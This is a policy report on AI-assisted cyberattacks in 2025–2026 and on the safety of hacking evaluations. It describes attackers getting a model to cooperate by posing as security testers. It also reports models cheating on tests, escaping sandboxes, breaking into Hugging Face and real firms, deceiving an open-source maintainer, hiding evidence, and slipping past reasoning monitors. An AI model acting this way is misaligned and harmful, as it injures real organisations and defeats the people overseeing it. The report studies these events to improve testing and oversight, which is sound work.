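In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Woodward and Rogoyski call it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at scale outside a laboratory. The attackers got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The model then looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

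The attackers were using Anthropic's model, so Anthropic could see their requests and the model's actions, which are good evidence of what the model did. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work is harder to interpret. An agent issues far more commands than a person does, so it would account for most of the actions in almost any count, even if people made every important decision. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence, but it is usually harder to establish who is behind an account than what the account was used for.

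The model's output also included exaggerated findings and fabricated results, so the attackers had to check it. Defenders in the British hackathons had a similar problem. Such errors matter less to attackers, because they can often test a stolen password just by trying it, whereas a defender's false lead can take an expert an afternoon to check.

Anthropic has since studied 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how they organise AI agents, and no longer for their technical skill. The sample leaves out anyone skilled enough to escape notice and anyone who used only other companies' models.

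### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, attackers needed American companies' models less. Many were using ARTEX, a free agent harness for penetration testing that had appeared on a code-sharing site that summer. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one and describes a goal in ordinary language. The agents then carry out most of the remaining work.

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints. Various attackers had used it since at least August against finance, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. In South Korea, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack, on the backup service of the software company ConnectWise, led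 to attempted sign-ins to the systems of more than 2,250 customers.

*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack. It also reports that Amazon found China-linked groups stealing the credentials that customers use to pay for AI models. The groups then used the stolen accounts to run agents that searched for more credentials.

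ARTEX's developer said it was meant for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October, but the withdrawal did very little to stop its spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Researchers first saw 7,596 of them (90%) after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to security researchers and legitimate testers, so these figures are not counts of attackers.

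*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's NCSC, reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin says the agency based this on incidents at organisations in several sectors and named ARTEX as the most prominent of six tools used in the attacks. The attackers combined these tools with cheap open models or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers.

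"Marked" is imprecise, and the nearest thing to a baseline is a count from earlier in the year, when the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that this rate had been fairly steady since the previous October and that hostile states were behind most of the incidents. But the count covers only the most serious cases, so it would exclude many AI-assisted attacks.

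The announcement also seems slightly at odds with the officials' remark three weeks earlier, reported by Martin, that exploitation had not yet risen to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true, because the autumn's attackers were getting in through old weaknesses such as forgotten keys and didn't need the new flaws.

The European Commission was among the victims. It detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and leave requests, for more than ten days. In public, the Commission said only that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026) quotes its spokesman declining to name either the tool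 or the attackers. A press report about the findings of CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, identified ARTEX.

On 19 November the European Commission had no evidence that a cyberattack had caused a data breach affecting its staff as a whole. Five days later Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, reported that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, the Commission's training website. Both statements can be true, but early accounts of an attack tend to be incomplete in this way.

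On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general, which American agencies now call "super intelligence". The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The warning draws on the FBI's own investigations and victims' reports. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, notes that the warning names no victims, and ThreatRoundup notes that it gives no count of incidents. Organisations can use the warning to check their own systems, but not to estimate how common these attacks are.

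### Japan's breach reports

Japan has published the best numbers. Businesses there report leaks of personal data to a regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the regulator's totals for unauthorised access, from which daily averages can be calculated.

| Period | Reports | Average per day |
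|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's and fifteen times the previous year's. The figures for 2026 leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is higher. The other headline figure, 260 million people affected, is about twice Japan's population because it includes each person once for every leak they appear in.

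These breach counts don't show how many attacks involved AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* refers more cautiously to concern about the possible use of Chinese-developed AI. It also cites experts who blame slow decisions inside Japanese organisations for letting the damage spread.

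Reports were already arriving at nearly twice the previous year's rate between April and August, and ARTEX didn't exist for most of that period, so something else was raising the numbers, perhaps other AI tools or something unrelated to AI. The jump in October is too large and sudden for a slow trend to explain, and it came when ARTEX was spreading fast. But a report reaches the regulator some time after the break-in. One break-in at a shared supplier can also produce reports from many of its customers, so the number of attacks may have risen by much less than a factor of five.

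### How investigators know that AI was involved

An AI agent and a human intruder can steal the same files and leave a system equally exposed, so investigators mostly have to infer an agent's involvement from how the intruder behaved. The signs the FBI lists are quick decisions, rapid changes to requests that fail, and immediate use of any password the intruder finds. Ordinary automated software is also fast, so speed alone is weak evidence of an AI agent. The FBI also lists traces specific to the tool ARTEX, including its name, which appears in the victim's records unless the user changes it.

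The evidence is much better when investigators get hold of the attacker's own equipment. The FBI's finding that ARTEX users mostly chose Chinese models came from copies of the tool that attackers controlled. The finding is probably right about those copies, but attackers who leave their control panels visible on the internet may not be typical. A competent spy agency, for example, presumably keeps its panels hidden.

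AI developers have the clearest view of misuse, but only by their own customers. If the group behind the 2025 campaign had used an open-weight model, Anthropic would have seen nothing. As attackers move to open-weight models, a developer's count of misuse could fall while total misuse rises.

Identifying the attackers is even harder. ARTEX came from a Chinese developer and mostly ran on Chinese models, but anyone could download both, so the use of ARTEX in an attack is poor evidence of who carried it out. The FBI has seen both criminals and state-backed groups use ARTEX.

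A rise in recorded attacks can also have several causes at once. More people may be attacking, or the same people may be attacking faster. Victims may have started checking for AI after the FBI told them what to look for. After a month of alarming news, people are also inclined to suspect AI in any incident. In mid-November, around the time of the FBI's alert, a run of failures began in the United States, including a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to flights and problems at major banks. Stanton (2026) found in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had linked none of them to the tool and had already traced several to technical faults.

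### Faster and cheaper, but mostly familiar

Most people who investigate attacks agree that AI has so far changed the speed and cost of attacks more than their nature. The NCSC found that AI tools gave the typical attacker no new capability, but that they worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. Woodward and Rogoyski reach the same view of earlier campaigns, which relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the security company's work for more than 625,000 customers, describes the evidence for entirely new types of attack as "limited rather than absent".

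This view is well supported, but investigators recognise familiar attacks more easily than unfamiliar ones, so their records would under-represent new methods even if attackers were using them.

The NCSC says that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because most large organisations have good basic security in some places but not in others. The FBI found that ARTEX was particularly good at breaking into neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old applications. These used to be fairly safe because no attacker had the time to look at all of them. An agent does have the time, so a weakness that was tolerable for ten years can become urgent.

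Speed can make an attack dangerous even when it is easy to detect. ARTEX sets off many alarms, but the FBI warns that an attack may be over before anyone can organise a response. CyberScoop's *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up* describes an earlier Booz Allen study that made a similar argument. In the study's example, an AI tool exploited one flaw in thousands of network devices in less than ten minutes, while the usual US deadline for installing an urgent fix was 15 days. Booz Allen benefits from such comparisons, but the gap is so wide that the argument hardly depends on the exact figures.

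### What the laboratory tests foresaw

The laboratory tests predicted much of this. By July, models on AISI's ranges could complete long attacks on small, weakly defended networks, and the autumn's attackers succeeded against weakly defended systems. The NCSC noticed in March that models were noisy and easy to detect, and they still were in November.

Tests had also shown the improvement in cheap models. In August Johnson reported research by XBOW, a company that builds AI for security testing. The research found that mid-priced models, which had got lost in moderately complex tasks six months earlier, could now finish most of them and were cheap enough to run repeatedly. The NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September.

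Model rankings were a worse guide. According to the FBI, attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable and cheap, and complied readily when users described the work as penetration testing. Booz Allen had ranked DeepSeek-V4-Flash only eleventh out of eighteen models in September. The firm's experiment with a better harness was much closer to what happened.

The tests also tended to measure one target at a time. Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges measure how good a model is against a chosen target, but criminals can often let the agent choose. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of getting into any one of 1,000 neglected systems. If testers made ten attempts on a cyber range with the same odds, there is an 82% chance that none would succeed, and they would report that the model had failed. An attacker who tried all 1,000 systems could expect to get into 20.

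Laboratory cost estimates may also be too high for some attackers. The groups Amazon found ran their agents on stolen accounts, so their victims paid for the tokens.

None of the attacks that the NCSC described in November involved original research like that which got GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra into Zero Energy in the laboratory. The attackers used weaker models, and most didn't need better ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one with its skills will be available to download between January and April 2027.

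## Cheating and unsanctioned actions during tests

Evaluators keep a transcript of what the model writes and does in each test. Transcripts from 2026 show models cheating to get the answer, and a few show them attacking real companies and people, though nobody had asked them to do either.

### How models cheat

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all the institute's cyber capability evaluations. Every model AISI checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. For example, some models looked for solutions online, and some attacked a machine that wasn't the target. AISI doesn't assume that the models meant to deceive anyone, since they may have misunderstood the rules.

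The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If every model had about 475 runs, chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that the way a developer trains its models has a large influence on cheating.

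The American centre studied the problem in 2025. Under its definition, published by NIST, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what the designers wanted to measure and what the task rewards. The centre used an AI tool to search its old transcripts. In 0.3% of runs on Cybench, models had succeeded by finding answers or walkthroughs online. In 4.8% of runs on an internal set of known vulnerabilities, the model had passed by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

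These rates are much lower than AISI's, but they include only successful cheating, while AISI also counts failed attempts. Both bodies treat their figures as minimums because searching transcripts misses some cases.

### Correcting the score

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks and submits 50 correct flags, 15 of which it found in solutions published online. It scores 50%, but it succeeded without using a published solution in only 35% of its attempts. A second model that solves 42% without cheating would rank below it, despite showing more skill.

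Suppose reviewers catch 12 of the 15 cheats. If they count these as failures, the score drops to 38%, which is still three points too high. If they discard the 12 attempts, the score is 38 out of 88, or 43%. Counting a cheat as a failure may be too harsh, because a model that looked up an answer might have worked it out anyway. It's better to close the loophole and repeat the attempts. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, repeating 12 short tasks would cost around $120.

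Cheating distorts scores most on the hardest tests, because models rarely pass them without cheating. If a model succeeds without cheating in 2% of runs and by cheating in another 4.8%, counting both as successes raises its score from 2% to 6.8%.

To find cheating, AISI has a language model read the transcripts and flag suspicious actions. Staff also review transcripts by hand before AISI publishes a capability result. AISI knows of no cheating that has inflated its published results, but it can't rule out cheating that its reviewers missed.

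Asking the model about its own behavior is much less reliable. Models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Checking for cheating is slow, and sometimes it can't make the result usable. For example, AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

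NIST also recommends preventing cheating by closing loopholes in the tasks, stating the rules clearly in the prompt, and agreeing on which tools a model may use for each benchmark. Clear rules make it easier to tell cheating from a misunderstanding, but they help less when the task itself is broken. In one AISI evaluation, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, and the model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage.

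### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models went much further, breaking into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a test. The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, which reported that an AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and data it hosts for the public. It told law enforcement about the break-in but didn't know whose agent was responsible.

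Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and run them in what it described as a highly isolated environment. The models escaped this environment and took the test solutions from Hugging Face's live database. OpenAI later found that they had also accessed a few accounts on other services.

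OpenAI has since shut down the prototype. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check what the models had done on the networks, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

### Tests in Irregular's environment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during these runs. All three cases involved test environments from Irregular, one of DSIT's suppliers. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

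In one case, the test's invented company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and accessed several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, a research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its own models also attacked a real website during an Irregular test, after a similar coincidence of names.

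The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which was in April. An evaluator therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its tests harmed nobody.

At first, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, mainly because the models had said they were in a simulation. It changed its mind in September. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and gave the model clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reasoning towards the answer that let it continue. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring now, because it kept going in most replays.

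By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and had searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. On 9 October it reported less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these, Claude had acted on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

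### AISI's incident with Mythos 5

AISI's own incident began on 25 July 2026, during a test that compared two cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The prompt listed the simulated networks that the models could attack but, as OpenAI points out, didn't explain how they could use the internet.

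In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions that went outside the limits of the test and were directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

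AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm from the behaviour, but admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would do the same in a fresh test, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

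AISI also accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. But models also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. The open connection explains how Mythos 5 could reach a maintainer, but not why it tried to deceive one.

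Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, who thinks people have wrongly lumped the summer's incidents together. OpenAI's models found a way out, Anthropic's had a connection by accident, and AISI provided one on purpose. The common factor, in his view, was that nobody was monitoring the tests. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice".

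### Replaying the incident

On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. The technical study behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

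The weakness of a replay is that the model is right to think the people are simulated, and it might behave differently if they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says it knows it is in one. The July incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 targeted real people.

Anthropic has the same difficulty judging whether its newer models are safer. In a simulated hacking task based on the Irregular incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. This is probably a real improvement, but the 30% may not be a good estimate of how often they would misbehave on the live internet.

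Anthropic's public response to the AISI incident hardened over time. In August, it called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By late October, it was calling Mythos 5's behaviour severe, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. Mythos 5 hid evidence and coordinated with other agents in AISI's test, whereas Anthropic had found no attempt to do either in the Irregular incidents.

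### Changes to the test environments

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. With support from the NCSC, it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be standard in its cyber tests.

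Real attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it may look weaker than it is. This effect may be small on some ranges, though, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy without internet access.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and then resumed them under new conditions, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out for any organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards:

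- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester first has the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states what is in and out of scope, and gives limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still works as a rule if someone has left a connection open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
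- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of scope.

Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough on its own. Anthropic tested new monitors that review reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 package incident because the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted that reasoning. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

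In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISSI issued joint guidance on securing test environments in October 2026. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed advice on the subject. The guidance encourages developers to use independent testing more and to write "shut down policies" for when to take a model or a test offline. It also warns them against relying solely on AI to monitor the model under test. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that month that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because the tests produce too much data for people to read.

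The guidance also recommends that "independent, external auditors" assess the developers' controls. Security firms are well suited to this, since checking whether an intruder could get out of a network is close to the work they already do. But hiring an outside firm doesn't guarantee that a test is safe. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, an outside firm, noticed the open connection.

### Liability, reporting and contract terms

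The Record lists liability and disclosure standards among the questions raised by the incidents. No public document yet settles who would have to pay if a test caused serious damage. OpenAI is an obvious candidate in the Hugging Face break-in because it designed and ran the test that led to it. Liability is harder to assign in the Irregular cases, where Irregular supplied the environment, Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, and neither knew about the connection. AISI, a public body, chose to connect its range to the internet and switched off filters with the developers' permission. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a promise to improve its procedures but probably not an acceptance of legal liability.

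A government could specify in its contracts whether it or the supplier pays for each kind of failure, and require the supplier to carry insurance. These terms wouldn't determine what either of them owes to a company that the model attacks, because that company hasn't signed the contract.

The rules on reporting also need work. The parties told each other and the public at very different speeds:

| Test | When models acted | Discovery | Public disclosure |
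|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | July 2026 | July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | From January 2026 | Three incidents on 24 July, a fourth in August | 30 July and September |
| AISI's range test | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August |

On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident, six days after discovering the activity and one day before publishing. Anthropic notified the organisations its models had attacked or tried to attack three days after identifying the incidents. These delays aren't scandalous, but a victim whose passwords have leaked needs to know within hours. OpenAI planned to establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes" with its outside testers, which suggests the existing ones weren't clear enough. A contract could set a deadline for warning victims and a later one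 for a full report.

Most of Anthropic's conditions would make sensible terms for a government contract. DSIT already set one of them in 2025, when it required SpecterOps to provide a worked solution to every task. DSIT's ban on showing the tasks to any model "with logging" needs more careful wording, because investigators can't reconstruct an incident without records. The contract could require the tester to keep full transcripts on its own systems but bar the developer from storing the tasks. It should also name someone with the authority to stop a test at any hour. The developer would have to give the tester access to the model's reasoning, which AISI didn't fully have for two of the models it checked for cheating.

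Without common conditions for testing, a firm that tests models from several developers could face a different set from each. Governments have started to work on common ones. Australia's government has published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. With support from Google, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts for a framework on outside access to models, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The workshops for it ended in December 2025, before any of these incidents came to light.

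The British and American governments have so far preferred advice to obligations. The guidance from CISA, the NSA and CAISSI is voluntary, and so is the American framework for testing models' hacking abilities that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI hopes that good practice will later inform formal standards, but says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. A government can still make voluntary guidance binding on the firms it pays by writing it into their contracts. Such terms wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing its own models on its own systems.

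## Independence, secrecy and conflicts of interest

Contract terms can make a test of an AI model's hacking risks safer, but they can't make the tester impartial. An evaluator that wants more work from a developer has a reason to judge that developer's models leniently. A firm that sells customers defences against AI attacks gains from alarming results. A government contractor has a reason not to embarrass the officials who decide whether to renew its contract, and which findings would embarrass them depends on their policy at the time.

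### Firms with several kinds of client

Irregular has ties to the UK government, AI developers and investors. Its paper *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes the firm as a partner to the UK government in vetting the hacking abilities of frontier models, and says OpenAI cites its evaluations in the safety reports for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Irregular also wrote a white paper with Anthropic, and Google DeepMind researchers used its platform for a paper on AI attacks. The firm has raised $80 million from investors and is building what it calls "the defensive systems that will secure the next generation of AI".

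DSIT gave Irregular, under its old name Pattern Labs, two contracts worth a total of £752,151 (around $1 million). Irregular probably depended more on at least one other client than on the British government.

Gray Swan, which DSIT hired for £440,000, also works for developers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the company's first open-weight model, states that Reflection commissioned Gray Swan to test it. In the cyber tests, an attacking AI made up to 200 attempts to get harmful help in each of 100 scenarios. The report also includes an "independent" cyber evaluation by Irregular. "Independent" presumably means that people outside Reflection ran the test, which doesn't establish that they had no stake in pleasing Reflection.

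| Firm | Work for governments | Commercial ties |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Two DSIT contracts | Tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, builds defences |
| Gray Swan | One DSIT contract | Tested Reflection's model at the company's request |
| Scale AI | First outside evaluator for the American centre | Sells training data and tests to developers |
| Booz Allen | Builds technology for US agencies | Partner of OpenAI, sells a defence against AI attackers |

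### Whether the ties bias the findings

A biased tester can skew results without falsifying anything, because it chooses the tasks, the agent harness and the token budget, which all affect the score. On AISI's short tasks, a larger token budget alone made the best models' time horizon about seven times as long. A firm could use a small budget to please a developer, or a large one to help sell defences.

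Developers can also substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Readers therefore can't tell whether an unwelcome finding was softened or withheld.

No public evidence shows that Irregular has done this. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on its long scenarios, which agrees with AISI's results on Zero Energy, a network that AISI built with a different supplier. But this agreement is a weak test of independence, because OpenAI had itself given GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating. It would be more informative to see what Irregular publishes when its findings contradict a client's.

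Defenders of the present arrangement can argue that few firms have the necessary skill, and those few naturally have several clients. This was a good argument in 2023, when the British Taskforce's parent department had one frontier AI researcher. It has been less convincing since 2025, when eighteen organisations bid for DSIT's research contract. However, the number of bidders doesn't show how many could build a range as hard as Zero Energy.

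The argument from access is better, because only developers have unreleased models and versions with the safeguards removed. A firm that has no relationship with them can test only what the public can use. Booz Allen had this problem in October, when two models refused its attack tests because the firm lacked special access. Governments also rely on developers' consent. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that the three companies, which could have declined, agreed to early testing as American officials grew alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos.

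Evaluators have ties to developers because they need access, but that doesn't justify hiding the ties. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to disclose their financial relationships, and standardising the terms of engagement so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want new ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit.

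Another of their proposals is a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors. A long one might have prevented Heidy Khlaaf, who had worked for OpenAI, from leading Trail of Bits' work for the British Taskforce, and few other people knew how to do the job.

### Khlaaf's case for independent assessment

Khlaaf is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of AI companies. In an interview excerpted by the institute, she argued that military and safety-critical systems have always needed someone independent to check companies' claims about them. She was responding to four contracts the Pentagon had awarded for commercial AI models. She said that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than those contracts had allowed. The Pentagon had also recently halved its office for operational testing. She thought,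 based on published evaluations, that the models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military uses.

Khlaaf also gave Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as an example of how easily a company can change a model's behaviour. Grok praised Hitler after xAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions. Khlaaf argued that AI companies, and even adversaries, can always push a model towards a particular view, which gives them too much power over military systems that use it. The example also suggests that an assessment can go out of date quickly, since one made before the change would no longer have described the system in use.

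Her standard comes from systems with a defined use. An engineer can check that a train's brakes stop it within a certain distance, but nobody can list everything a criminal might ask a frontier model to do. An assessor of hacking risk therefore can't certify a model as safe the way an engineer certifies brakes. If anything, this strengthens her case for independence, because without a fixed standard, more depends on the assessor's judgement.

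### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Testers have good reasons to keep their tasks secret. Models could learn the answers in training, and attackers could use the tasks. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that detailed hacking benchmarks could help malicious groups evaluate or improve their own systems.

The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the tester. For example, the public knows about the set-up error on Zero Energy only because AISI reported it. A tester that missed the error or chose not to disclose it would have published the same perfect scores without the warning.

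Testers could publish much of what outsiders need to judge a secret test without helping attackers. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, and a model must solve 60% of them to count as dangerous. A model with a 65% chance of solving each task would fall short nearly one time in five by chance. With 500 tasks, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Publishing the number of tasks would therefore help outsiders judge how far to trust the result without revealing any of the tasks. So would publishing the token budget, the number of attempts, the number of people behind a human baseline, and the tester's other clients.

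Two testers can also check each other's results without publishing their tasks. AISI and Irregular did something like this in their joint study of token budgets and reached the same conclusion on separate private tasks. Agreement between testers with different clients would be even more convincing.

Judging the quality of the tasks themselves is harder, because somebody has to inspect them. Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from industries that already share secrets with auditors. Part of an audit team could inspect sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Readers of the redacted version would still have to take some findings on trust, but they would no longer be relying on the developer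 alone.

### Levels of assurance

An audit deserves less confidence if the auditors rely on the developer's own account than if they check that account against the developer's records. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit can establish.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.

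At higher levels, auditors take less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and procedures. At AAL-4, they could rule out deception by the company on anything that matters to the findings. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible and would require new technical methods. The paper recommends that governments, philanthropists and developers fund the research and early trials.

An audit of the whole company can cover unreleased models, which an audit of released products alone would miss. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was an unreleased OpenAI research prototype.

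The paper also proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. AISI's experience with Mythos Preview shows why this is useful. A newer version of the model, with the same name, completed a simulated attack that the earlier one had failed to complete.

Somebody would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation scheme with several tiers and specialisms. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants who audit American listed companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Governments could speed up the adoption of audits by requiring them for the AI systems they buy.

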